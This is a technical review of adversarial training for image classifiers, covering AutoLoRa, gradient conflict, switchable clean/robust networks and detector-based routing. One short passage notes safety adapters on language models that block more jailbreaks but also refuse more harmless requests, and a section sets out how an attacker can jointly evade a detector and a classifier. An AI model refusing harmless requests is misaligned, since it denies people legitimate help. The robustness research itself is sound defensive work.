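The stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 3.49 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.39 points. Split BN raised clean accuracy by 4.72 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.35 points. The most robust version had no separate branch. These results make it harder to attribute AutoLoRa's gains in robustness to separation, though AutoLoRa fine-tunes a pretrained network and these networks were trained from scratch.

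Asym-TRADES performs about as well as LBGAT, an existing distillation method that uses a separate network as the teacher. Because of this, Waseda and colleagues suggest that distillation works by avoiding gradient conflict and mixed normalization. The results would also fit the opposite explanation, that the stop-gradient works because it turns the clean prediction into a teacher.

The full AR-AT method also improves clean accuracy more than robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack, 6.57 and 0.48 points above TRADES. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, it beat TRADES by 14.90 points on clean images but was 2.70 points less robust. Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of the two accuracies, which favours methods with large gains in clean accuracy.

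### What else could explain AutoLoRa's gain

AutoLoRa keeps the clean cross-entropy from updating the feature extractor. Adversarial training without a clean loss does the same, and it has no gradient conflict because it has only one objective. If removing the clean gradient were enough to improve robustness, this simpler method should be more robust than TRADES.

In Waseda and colleagues' baselines, TRADES, which has conflicting gradients, was more robust under AutoAttack than purely adversarial training, which doesn't. Its advantage was 2.94 to 6.12 points across all four combinations of dataset and network, although its clean accuracy was 1.08 to 2.52 points lower. TRADES differs in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that conflict is harmless, but it shows that a method with conflicting gradients can be more robust than one without them.

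As evidence of a causal link, Xu and colleagues report that TWINS had both higher gradient similarity and higher robust accuracy than the baseline. Their results also allow a rough comparison across datasets. If gradient conflict hurts performance, AutoLoRa should help most where the conflict was strongest. With a ResNet-18, its gain over the baseline under AutoAttack was 1.54 points on textures, 1.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on birds, where the gradients agreed for part of the training. That order fits the explanation, but the gains in clean accuracy were in the opposite order, at 0.86, 2.69 and 3.12 points, and under PGD-10 the gain was larger on birds than on CIFAR-10. Three datasets are too few to establish whether reducing conflict caused the gains.

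Distillation could instead explain AutoLoRa's gains, and this fits its weaker results on CIFAR-10 when the branch had a low rank. The loss could also explain them, because it includes a cross-entropy term on the perturbed images that the baseline's loss lacks. AutoLoRa could therefore gain from the true labels without any branch.

The loss schedule may also contribute. AR-AT takes part of it from AutoLoRa, setting α to the previous epoch's clean training accuracy and β to one minus that accuracy. Waseda and colleagues compared the schedule with five pairs of fixed weights on CIFAR-10. With the WideResNet, the schedule reached 52.72% accuracy under PGD-20, while the best fixed pair reached 50.35% but had 0.90 points more clean accuracy. With the ResNet-18, the schedule made almost no difference, at 52.13% compared with 52.27%.

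A schedule can therefore raise robust accuracy by more than two points in some networks. AutoLoRa's average gain over its baseline was 1.76 points under AutoAttack. These figures are only loosely comparable because AutoLoRa also increases the weight of its KL term as clean accuracy rises, while AR-AT keeps γ fixed.

Finally, better tuning might have improved the baseline. When Xu and colleagues tried three learning rates on CIFAR-100, the baseline was most accurate on both clean and attacked images at the lowest rate, 0.001, so an even lower rate might have worked better. Their settings for each dataset also include no separate value of β, which controls the baseline's balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

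Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a version of AutoLoRa that keeps the loss and schedules but removes the branch. The closest test removes only the learning rate schedule, so it does not rule out the other explanations.

### Evidence from multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network on several tasks have studied gradient conflict for years. Gradient surgery methods remove from each task's gradient the part that points against another task's gradient. The one-weight example shows a possible weakness, which is that the starting point can determine the tradeoff between clean and adversarial loss even when surgery removes the conflict. Starting from w = 3, both gradients push the weight down until it reaches 1. Past that point they conflict, surgery cancels both, and training stops with a clean loss of about 0 and an adversarial loss of about 2. Starting from w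 = −3, the two losses are swapped.

The obvious alternative is to keep a weighted sum of the losses and choose good weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared this approach with several specialized methods, including gradient surgery. They judged each method against the Pareto front, the set of results in which no task can improve without another getting worse. For convex losses, fixed weights can reach every point on this front, so no other method can beat well-chosen weights. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, so the comparison needs experiments.

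Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to translate English into French and Chinese, using nine fixed weightings of the two tasks and six learning rates, to trace the trade-off front for fixed weights. The specialized methods reached this front but did not improve on it. Most of them hardly changed the task weights during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. On a street-scene dataset with region labelling and depth estimation as the tasks, the specialized methods did clearly worse than fixed weights.

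On CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to predict, fixed weights had an average test error of 9.23%, compared with 9.35% for a common form of gradient surgery. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay mattered far more than the choice of method. Earlier papers reported errors from 8.71% to 9.99% for the same fixed-weight baseline. Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many published gains.

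They also found that repeating a run with different random seeds can understate the uncertainty. In a translation experiment, searching over three learning rates produced a standard deviation six to seven times as large as changing the seed did. Xu and colleagues' t-tests for AutoLoRa cover only variation between seeds, so they cannot show whether a wider search would have closed the gap, although the baseline was better tuned than many.

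Other work also broadly supports fixed weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that even equal weights often perform as well as specialized methods, and that the main obstacle to using gradient-based methods is memory. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes earlier findings that avoiding competition between gradients can worsen performance.

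Convenience is part of the case for specialized methods. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that equal weights can leave some tasks with poor results. *AutoScale* (2025) points out that finding better weights usually takes several training runs. With only a clean and an adversarial loss, the search covers just one ratio, but each run takes a lot of compute because of the attack steps. An automatic rule could therefore be worth using even if it only matched the best fixed weights.

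None of this work trains on adversarial images, which change along with the network. It is still a reason to compare against a well-tuned baseline before attributing a gain to reduced conflict.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conflict more directly in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* by changing the amount of conflict and keeping everything else the same. They trained small transformers, with every parameter shared between the two tasks, to draw a grid of coloured cells from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Across 63 training runs, the amount of conflict early in training had a correlation of only −0.20 with the final combined score (95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08, which includes zero).

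They then removed an increasing share of the component of one task's gradient that lay along the other's. Removing all of it lowered the combined score by 0.002, far less than the 0.037 spread between random seeds. Before correction, the gradients still conflicted about as much as ever, so the network kept producing the conflict.

However, the network had very little conflict to remove. Their measure, which averages the negative similarities across parts of the network, was only 0.005 before the intervention. Xu and colleagues reported similarities of around −0.4 on textures, and removing conflict on that scale might have a larger effect. The experiment is more useful as an example of how to test AutoLoRa than as evidence against it.

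### The missing experiment

A similar test of AutoLoRa would need only a small change to its code. AutoLoRa uses a stop-gradient to keep the clean cross-entropy from updating the feature extractor. An experimenter could instead let through a fraction k of that gradient and keep the branch, loss terms and schedules unchanged. Setting k = 0 gives AutoLoRa, and k = 1 restores the full clean gradient. If gradient conflict is harmful, robust accuracy should fall as k rises, without a large enough gain in clean accuracy to offset the loss.

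A few more runs would separate the other explanations:

| Training run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Baseline with a full search over β and the learning rate | Whether tuning alone closes the gap |
| AutoLoRa's three loss terms and schedules, with no branch | Whether the loss and schedules account for the gain |
| The same run with a stop-gradient on the clean prediction in the KL term | Whether a fixed target helps without extra parameters |
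| AutoLoRa with a separate, frozen clean network as the teacher | Whether the teacher needs to share weights with the student |

Every run should start from the same pretrained network, have the same tuning budget, and use validation images rather than test images to select its final weights. The evaluation should measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack and report results at several balances between clean and robust accuracy, so that trading one for the other isn't mistaken for an improvement.

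In every run, experimenters should measure the gradients of the clean and adversarial cross-entropy through the ordinary path. For AutoLoRa, they can calculate the clean gradient without using it to update the feature extractor. If the two gradients still point in opposite directions, the branch has kept the clean gradient from changing the shared weights but has not resolved the conflict between the objectives.

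## Can one model be switched between clean and robust behaviour?

A network trained with separate parameters for the clean and adversarial objectives may still be unable to change its behaviour after training, depending on which of those parameters are kept at inference.

| Design | Separate during training | Kept at inference | Available behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual BN | A set of BNs for each kind of image | Both sets | Clean or robust mode |
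| Separate tokens or other adapters | A few parameters for each kind of image | Both sets | Clean mode, robust mode or a blend |
| AdvProp | Auxiliary BNs for adversarial images | Main BNs | Clean mode only |
| AR-AT | Auxiliary BNs for clean images | Main BNs | One fixed robust network |
| AutoLoRa | LoRA branch for clean images | Feature extractor and classifier head | One fixed robust network |
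| Generalist++ | Two whole networks | Their running average | One fixed robust network |

Waseda and colleagues see AR-AT's single fixed network as an advantage because nobody has to choose a set of BN layers for each image. They write that dual BN and AdvProp both require this choice. AdvProp requires it only if someone wants robustness from it, since Xie and colleagues designed it to run in clean mode.

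A switchable network is useful mostly because it can change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining. Comparing five balances normally requires running adversarial training five times. The best balance may also change during use, for example when a self-driving car enters a less predictable environment.

### Once-for-all Adversarial Training

*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes the balance between the clean and adversarial losses an input to the network. The hybrid loss gives the adversarial part a weight of λ and the clean part a weight of 1 − λ.

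Normally λ is fixed before training, so each value needs its own network. In Once-for-all Adversarial Training (OAT), λ varies from image to image, and the network takes each image's value as an input.

It receives λ through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) layers, one after each BN layer. In each FiLM layer, two small networks turn λ into a scale γ and an offset b for every channel:

h′ = γ(λ) · h + b(λ)

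Hou and Liu's budget-controlled scales and offsets work in much the same way, but OAT keeps the budget at 8/255, and λ changes only the weight given to resisting the attack. The small networks receive each value of λ as its own random vector of 128 numbers, nearly orthogonal to the others, rather than as a plain number. This raised the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.53% to 93.68%.

One training step works as follows:

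1. The program draws a batch of images and, for each image, a value of λ from the list 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. It perturbs the images with seven steps of PGD.
3. It computes the clean and adversarial losses with the same λ as input, and weights them by 1 − λ and λ.
4. It updates the shared weights and the small networks inside the FiLM layers.

Switching did not work with ordinary batch normalization. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy between 61.81% and 62.62% and clean accuracy below 94%. The network had learned to handle adversarial images, and its new input had little effect.

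Wang and colleagues fixed this with dual BN, but they assigned the BNs differently from Xie and Yuille. The network uses one set of BNs when λ is 0 and the second set for every other value, so the second set handles both clean and perturbed images.

They explain the need for two sets of BNs by the different statistics of clean and adversarial features, but their own control fits that explanation poorly. When they left the purely clean objective (λ = 0) out of training, a single ordinary set was enough. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy stayed within half a point of separately trained networks, although the best clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with dual BN. One set could evidently handle both clean and adversarial images, but not the combination of a purely clean objective with objectives that include attacks, which is closer to the two-task hypothesis.

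With dual BN, changing the input moved one WideResNet on SVHN from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. The 2.6-point gain in clean accuracy came with a loss of almost 25 points of robust accuracy.

To test whether this flexibility reduces accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each value of λ on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has fewer but larger images. OAT's combinations of clean and robust accuracy were close to those of the separate networks and sometimes better. On SVHN this also held for values of λ that never appeared in training, such as 0.25 and 0.7, so OAT was not limited to the six values it was trained on. An extension called OATS adds the network's width as a second input, which lets a user trade accuracy for speed as well.

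These robust accuracies come from seven-step PGD. Tests on SVHN with FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and 20-step PGD gave similar results, but none of these is a strong attack.

The 37.32% at λ = 0 is the least certain figure, because that setting has no adversarial loss of its own. Zhang and colleagues' dual-BN network had almost no robustness to AutoAttack in clean mode.

### Noise in the weights

FiLM layers make a network larger and slower. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022) calculated in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off* that the layers increase the storage for a ResNet-34 from 21.28 to 31.4 megabytes, or 47%, at eight bits per weight.

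OAT was also sensitive to the list of λ values. Changing the list shifted clean accuracy by up to 11.03 points and robust accuracy by up to 21.97, and some lists gave no robustness at λ = 0. Wang and colleagues had found two lists almost equivalent, but one contained all the values in the other plus two more.

The alternative, called FLOAT, replaces the FiLM layers with random noise in the weights. For the weights θ of one layer:

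θ′ = θ + λ · a · η

Here η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and a is a single learned number that sets its strength. During training λ is either 0 or 1. Clean images in the first half of each batch pass through the original weights and one set of batch normalization layers, and perturbed images in the second half pass through the noisy weights and another set. The two losses count equally, and gradient descent updates the weights and the noise strengths together.

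A user can scale the noise at inference by any number from 0 to 1. The idea came from an adversarially trained network with noisy weights, in which turning the noise down after training lowered robustness and raised clean accuracy.

Behaviour does not change smoothly across the range, because the network has to switch from one set of BNs to the other at some point. By default, it uses the adversarial set whenever there is any noise. Kundu and colleagues also tried switching at the halfway point. At a setting of 0.2, this version had 4.95 points more clean accuracy than the default, averaged over five datasets. Its robust accuracy was 12.37 points lower, even though it used twice as much noise. The choice of BNs seems to account for much of the change in behaviour, but the main experiments do not include dual BN without noise.

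FLOAT trains up to 1.43 times as fast as OAT. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to FLOAT omitting OAT's extra layers and using fewer values of λ. But FLOAT was also up to 1.37 times as fast as ordinary hybrid training, which has no extra layers and uses one fixed λ. Most of the speed-up more likely comes from FLOAT generating adversarial examples for only half of each batch.

### Separate subsets of weights

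A follow-up method, SMART, gives each mode its own subset of the weights. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a ResNet can lose many weights from its later layers with little harm, but far fewer from its early ones. SMART therefore shares all the early weights. In the later layers, it uses two overlapping random masks, one for clean images and the other for adversarial images. Each mask is fixed before training and selects half of the weights. SMART also keeps FLOAT's noise and dual BN.

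These results are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at 8/255. The first row gives results for a separately trained network for each mode.

| Method | Clean mode: clean (%) | Clean mode: robust (%) | Robust mode: clean (%) | Robust mode: robust (%) | Weights, relative to one ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 94.81 | 0.84 | 87.43 | 55.72 | 2 or more |
| OAT | 92.82 | 21.72 | 88.15 | 53.67 | 1.47 |
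| FLOAT | 95.22 | 21.97 | 89.01 | 56.31 | 1.00 |
| SMART | 95.26 | 19.36 | 89.04 | 57.84 | 0.54 |

FLOAT and SMART match or beat the separate networks in both modes. OAT scores lower here than in its own paper, by about two points on clean accuracy in clean mode and two points on robustness in robust mode.

SMART's figure of 0.54 appears to count only the weights that one mode uses. In the later layers, each mask selects half of the weights and a quarter of all the weights are in both masks, so a network that can run in either mode has to store three-quarters of them. SMART needs about half as many extra additions as FLOAT, which adds noise to every weight in robust mode.

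All three switchable networks keep about 20% robust accuracy in clean mode, compared with less than 1% for a separately trained clean network. The filters they share with the robust mode may partly explain this, but the result needs testing with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. SMART's only other test uses FGSM, an even weaker attack. The FLOAT experiments include a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, where FLOAT was more robust than separately trained networks at similar or better clean accuracy.

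The most informative SMART experiment varied how much the two modes share:

| Early layers | Overlap of masks | Robust mode: clean (%) | Robust mode: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights for each mode | None | 43.20 | 9.68 |
| All weights shared | None | 84.60 | 51.56 |
| All weights shared | A quarter of later weights | 89.04 | 57.84 |

Each mode uses the same number of weights in the last two rows. Letting some of the later weights learn from both objectives raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by 6.3. More separation therefore lowered both accuracies here, whereas it should have raised them if conflicting gradients in shared weights were the main obstacle. Kundu and colleagues suggest that weights trained on both clean and adversarial images generalize better.

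### Adversarial model soups

OAT learns intermediate settings during training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that their vision transformer with separate tokens does not need to. They simply mixed the two trained tokens:

φ = β · φ_clean + (1 − β) · φ_adv

They call the result an adversarial model soup, after an earlier practice of averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks. Setting β = 1 gives clean mode and β = 0 gives robust mode. As β increases from 0 to 1, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls smoothly. The other adapters they tried, including separate layer normalization parameters, behaved the same way.

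One obvious alternative is to run the network in both modes and average the predicted probabilities. The other is to train a clean network and a robust network independently and interpolate all their weights. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for each.

| β | Mixed tokens: clean (%) | Averaged predictions: clean (%) | Independent networks: clean (%) | Independent networks: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
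| 0 | 78.25 | 78.25 | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| 0.1 | 78.63 | 79.97 | 28.72 | 8.56 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 83.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 83.73 | 78.56 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 83.76 | 83.76 | 82.64 | 0.00 |

Averaging the weights of two independent networks gives accuracy close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Two networks can solve the same problem with their internal features arranged differently, and averaging their weights then preserves neither arrangement. Rebuffi and colleagues tentatively suggest that soups work because the two modes of the token network share nearly all their weights.

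Whole networks can be interpolated if they start from the same model. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes fine-tuning one robust classifier into several versions, each resistant to a different type of attack, and then mixing their weights to balance robustness across the attack types.

Averaged predictions gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than mixed tokens, but every image must pass through the network twice. A soup takes no more compute than a single network. Rebuffi and colleagues ran their strongest attack on the robust mode but do not report results under that attack for the mixtures.

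Mixing also works slightly beyond the two ends, though the gains are so small that they could be due to chance. Clean accuracy was 83.81% at β = 1.05, 0.05 points higher than at β = 1, and robust accuracy was 52.26% at β = −0.05, 0.07 points higher than at β = 0.

The best setting depends on the images. On pictures whose shape and texture match different labels, accuracy was 39.77% in clean mode and 56.48% in robust mode. On ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, accuracy fell from 38.37% in clean mode to 13.39% in robust mode. Averaged over ImageNet and seven variants, the best soup scored 61.23%, four points above a strong fine-tuned transformer of the same size. Clean mode alone scored 61.18%, so nearly all of that gain comes from the training.

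### Scaling a LoRA branch

A LoRA branch looks like a natural control for the same purpose. If the branch stays in the network, a user can multiply it by a number s:

W′ = W + s · BA

If AutoLoRa's LoRA branch were scaled by a factor s, s = 0 would give the robust network that Xu and colleagues deploy, and s = 1 would restore the clean path that they discard. They evaluate only the network without the branch. No one appears to have published a test of scaling a LoRA branch between clean and robust behaviour in an image classifier under adversarial attack.

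The soups are a reason for optimism, since their tokens were also trained only at the two ends. But AutoLoRa's KL term pulls the predictions of its two paths together, so the difference between s = 0 and s = 1 might be small. Batch normalization is another difficulty, because changing s changes the inputs to each BN layer and the stored statistics may no longer fit, as happened when Zhang and colleagues swapped statistics between the branches of a dual-BN network. An experimenter would therefore have to recalibrate the statistics and attack the network separately at every value of s.

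The closest experiment, in *MixAT* (2025), is on language models. The LoRA branch holds the weight changes from adversarial training, so scaling it by 0 gives the original model. *MixAT* varied the scale from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25 on Zephyr-7B. As the scale rose, attacks succeeded less often and the model gradually became less useful. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

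Two studies of image classifiers come close to this kind of switching in other ways. *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) subtracts the weights of an ordinary network from those of one trained on images with natural corruptions, not adversarial attacks. Adding the difference to an ordinary network makes it more robust to those corruptions, and removing it restores the original exactly. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes interpolation of model parameters as a baseline for adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models. Its own fine-tuning method had higher average clean and robust accuracy across 16 datasets.

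Recent work on language models shows that scaling and swapping low-rank adapters is practical, though it does not address altered pixels. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small safety adapters whose strength a provider can change during use. Higher strengths blocked more jailbreak attempts but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) kept two adapters loaded on a nine-billion-parameter model. Switching between them, or back to the plain model, took about 4 to 9 milliseconds, and each adapter needed about 0.1 GiB of memory.

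## Who decides which mode to use

In the NoFrost paper, Wang and colleagues object that a dual-BN network has no information about whether an image is clean or attacked, and so no basis for choosing which set of layers to use. Rebuffi and colleagues concede that their two tokens have the same problem, and suggest adversarial model soups partly to avoid it.

The objection affects how to read published results. With two tokens and equal loss weights, Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer scores 83.56% on clean images in clean mode and 49.87% under PGD-40 in robust mode. Some of their plots pair scores this way and are labeled accordingly, but only a network that always picked the right mode would achieve both. Someone could deploy either clean mode, which has 0.01% robust accuracy, or robust mode, which has 77.69% clean accuracy.

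### The break-even point

Suppose that a share p of the incoming images are attacked. The overall accuracy of each mode is then:

clean mode: 83.56 · (1 − p) + 0.01 · p

robust mode: 77.69 · (1 − p) + 49.87 · p

Robust mode is 5.87 points less accurate than clean mode on clean images and 49.86 points more accurate on attacked ones. The two modes are therefore equally accurate overall when the share of attacked images is 5.87 / (5.87 + 49.86), or about 10.5%. Clean mode makes fewer mistakes when the share is lower.

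This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as one on a clean image, robust mode becomes the better choice once about 1.2% of images are attacked. The break-even point also varies a lot between networks. For Zhang and colleagues' dual-BN ResNet-18, tested with AutoAttack, it is 21% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 59% at 16/255.

Another alternative to robust mode is a network trained only on adversarial images, which scored 76.88% clean and 56.19% robust accuracy on the same architecture. With equal loss weights, robust mode is better than both clean mode and this network only when between 10.5% and 11.4% of images are attacked. With α = 0.4, robust mode is the best choice over a wider range, from about 9.5% to 25.5%. Someone who will pick one mode and keep it would therefore want the equal-weight network mainly for its clean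 mode.

### Choosing for a period or a group

An operator can choose a mode by image source, without inspecting individual images. For example, a company might receive half its images from its own cameras, where 0.1% are attacked, and half from public uploads, where 20% are. Using clean mode for the cameras and robust mode for the uploads would give an overall accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 75.2% for clean mode on everything and 74.9% for robust mode on everything.

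If the operator sets the mode in advance, an attacker can't change it by altering an image's pixels. The attacker can still look for a way to submit images through the cameras' channel, or wait until the operator switches to clean mode. The share of attacked images is therefore not fixed, since attackers tend to go where attacks work. This weakens any break-even calculation, but the operator can at least revise the setting when attacks increase.

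### Choosing for each image

A router instead decides separately for each image. In the simplest version, a detector sends suspicious images to robust mode and the rest to clean mode. Let h be its hit rate, the share of attacked images it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of clean images it flags. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the whole system has:

clean accuracy = 83.56 − 5.87 · f

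robust accuracy = 0.01 + 49.86 · h

A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give 83.3% clean and 44.9% robust accuracy, close to the best of both modes. Whether it is worth using depends on how common attacks are:

| Images attacked (%) | Clean mode for all (%) | Robust mode for all (%) | Router (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| 1 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
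| 10 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| 50 | 41.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |

To beat clean mode, a router needs:

h / f > 0.118 · (1 − p) / p

When 1% of images are attacked, the router beats always using clean mode only if its detector's hit rate is at least 11.7 times its false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, even a detector that caught every attack would have to keep false alarms below 0.85%. When attacks are common, the router has to beat always using robust mode, and misses matter more. At 50%, a detector with 5% false alarms can miss at most 11% of attacks.

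### Attacking the router

All of this assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about it can either get past the detector and fool clean mode, or set off the detector and fool robust mode. The usual robust accuracy of robust mode measures resistance only to the second attack. Clean mode has almost no resistance of its own, so the detector is practically the only defence against the first.

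To attack both parts together, the attacker can adjust the pixels to raise:

L(clean mode's output, y) − c · D(x̃)

D is the detector's score for "attacked", and c sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. If evasion always works, the detector's hit rate falls to zero. The example router would then have 0.01% robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy than clean mode alone, so using clean mode alone would be better.

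A hard switch between modes also makes testing harder. The decision jumps at a threshold and gives PGD no useful gradient there, so an ordinary attack may stall and make the system look robust. A proper test uses the detector's score before the threshold is applied, or attacks each route separately and counts a success on either.

### Gated batch normalization

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, built a router into every normalization layer. Their network faces three types of attack, which limit the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), the overall length of the perturbation (ℓ₂), or the sum of all the changes (ℓ₁). Each layer has four BNs, one for clean images and one for each type. A small gate network estimates the probability g of each kind of input, and the layer mixes the four results accordingly:

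output = Σ g_k · BN_k(x)

During training, the type of each image is known from how it was made, so the program sends the image through the matching batch normalization (BN) layer and trains the gates to predict the type. At inference, using only the most likely BN worked about as well as mixing all four.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues added a two-way gate to dual BN because they considered choosing the branch by hand infeasible for a defence. These are their results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget slightly below 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no attack of any type succeeds.

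| Network | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ attacks (%) | All attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network without separate BNs | 79.1 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| Dual BN with a two-way gate | 79.4 | 40.1 | 20.7 |
| Gated batch normalization | 80.7 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

The gates in the first layer correctly classified 79.7% of clean images and 84.8% of those with ℓ∞ perturbations. In the last layer, these rates were only 62.7% and 69.4%. A single detector with the first layer's rates would raise false alarms on about a fifth of clean images. On the two-token transformer, it would do better than clean mode only if more than about 2.7% of images were attacked. Inference was also slower, taking 2.0 seconds for 10,000 images compared with 0.6 for an ordinary network.

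Liu and colleagues tried to attack the gates by further perturbing adversarial images so that the gates would misjudge their type. Some gates still predicted the type fairly well, and the network classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly. This test was meant to be harder than ordinary PGD attacks, but it was easier, since accuracy under those attacks was only 58.5% to 69.5%. The extra perturbation was designed to fool the gates, not to cause a wrong label, and may have undone some of the original attack. A joint attack on the gates and the classifier would be more informative.

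Other results also suggest that the attacks had difficulty finding a useful direction. More steps should make an attack stronger, but a single step of FGSM lowered accuracy to 56.0%, while PGD with 1,000 steps lowered it only to 58.1% and an iterative version of FGSM only to 72.9%.

AutoAttack's version of PGD left the gated dual-BN network with 53.5% accuracy, but the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 14.5%. The paper gives 40.8% for the full AutoAttack ensemble, which cannot be right if the tests used the same images, because the ensemble counts an image as robust only when all four attacks, including Square Attack, fail.

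### What a reliable detector would imply

Detection is closely related to robust classification, although it sounds easier because a detector only has to flag an input as adversarial. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a robust detector for perturbations of size ε can be turned into a similarly robust classifier for perturbations of size ε/2.

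The conversion starts with a classifier and detector that label a clean image correctly and raise no alarm. For any perturbation of that image within ε, they either raise an alarm or still give the right label. Given a copy of the image perturbed by at most ε/2, the conversion searches everything within ε/2 of that copy for an image that raises no alarm. The search must succeed because the clean original is in range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct.

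No one could run this search on real photographs because there are too many combinations to check. With ε = 4/255, each colour value has up to five settings within the search range, and a 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. The resulting classifier is useful only as a sanity check, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

Suppose the example router's detector kept its 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate against attackers trying to evade it at a budget of 8/255. Clean mode labels 83.56% of clean images correctly. Subtracting 5 points for false alarms and 10 for misses leaves at least 68.6% of images that meet the check's conditions. A classifier with 68.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 would therefore exist, at least in principle. By comparison, Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer reached 54.15% under their strongest attack at 4/255.

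Tramèr examined 14 published detectors in a similar way and found that the claims for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. The claims could still be true, since a much better but impractically slow classifier might exist, but weak evaluation is the more likely explanation. Claims that a router achieves nearly the best of both modes deserve the same suspicion.

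### Mixing both modes

Another option is to run every image through both modes and combine the results, so that nobody has to choose. In the NoFrost experiments, Wang and colleagues did this with dual BN by averaging the logits z, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities:

z = (1 − γ) · z_clean + γ · z_adv

They also tried mixing the two BNs' outputs in every layer or in a random selection of layers. Averaging the logits gave the best tradeoff of these methods, but it was still much worse than NoFrost's.

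Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two modes' probabilities instead. The best average scored 62.18% on ImageNet and its seven variants, none of which includes adversarial attacks. This was about a point more than the best soup. Averaging two independently trained networks gave 58.99%.

Averaging probabilities has a useful property that averaging logits lacks. Give the robust classifier a weight w and the clean one 1 − w. However badly an attack fools the clean classifier, it can favour a wrong label by at most 1 in probability, which contributes 1 − w to the mixture. The correct label therefore stays on top if the robust classifier's lead for it, under every allowed perturbation, is greater than:

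(1 − w) / w

With w = 0.6, the robust classifier needs a lead of at least 0.67, for example 80% for the correct label and 10% for the runner-up. With w at 0.5 or below, no lead is enough. Logits have no upper limit, so a confidently wrong clean classifier can outweigh the robust one even with a small weight.

The requirement is hard to meet because adversarially trained networks are usually not very confident. Yatong Bai and colleagues have developed two methods, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS, that mix the probabilities of a clean classifier and a robust one. MixedNUTS also transforms the robust classifier's outputs before mixing, to make that classifier more confident when it is right.

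A mixture is easier to evaluate than a pair of modes because it has one clean accuracy and one robust accuracy. But the attack has to target the whole mixture, because combining robust accuracies measured on the separate parts would repeat the original mistake.

### Which branch produced the figure?

Some papers give a single set of results for a network with two branches. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and lung CT images. They compared ordinary training with dual-BN training on clean and adversarial images. They measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

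The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.952 on lung tumours, and the dual-BN network had 0.955. The X-ray results varied more: with the dual-BN network, AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart but fell from 0.865 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung. Han and colleagues found no significant differences and concluded that the dual-BN networks matched ordinary ones in diagnosis while resisting attacks better. With only 202 X-rays in the test set and a strict threshold of p < 0.001, the significance test could easily have missed a real difference.

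The bigger problem is that the tables label the second network "Robust model, with dual batch norms" without identifying which branch produced the AUCs. The results would be impressive if they came from the adversarial branch, because one classifier would then combine ordinary diagnostic performance with robustness. But they could instead come from the clean branch, which may have no useful robustness, as in the two-token transformer.

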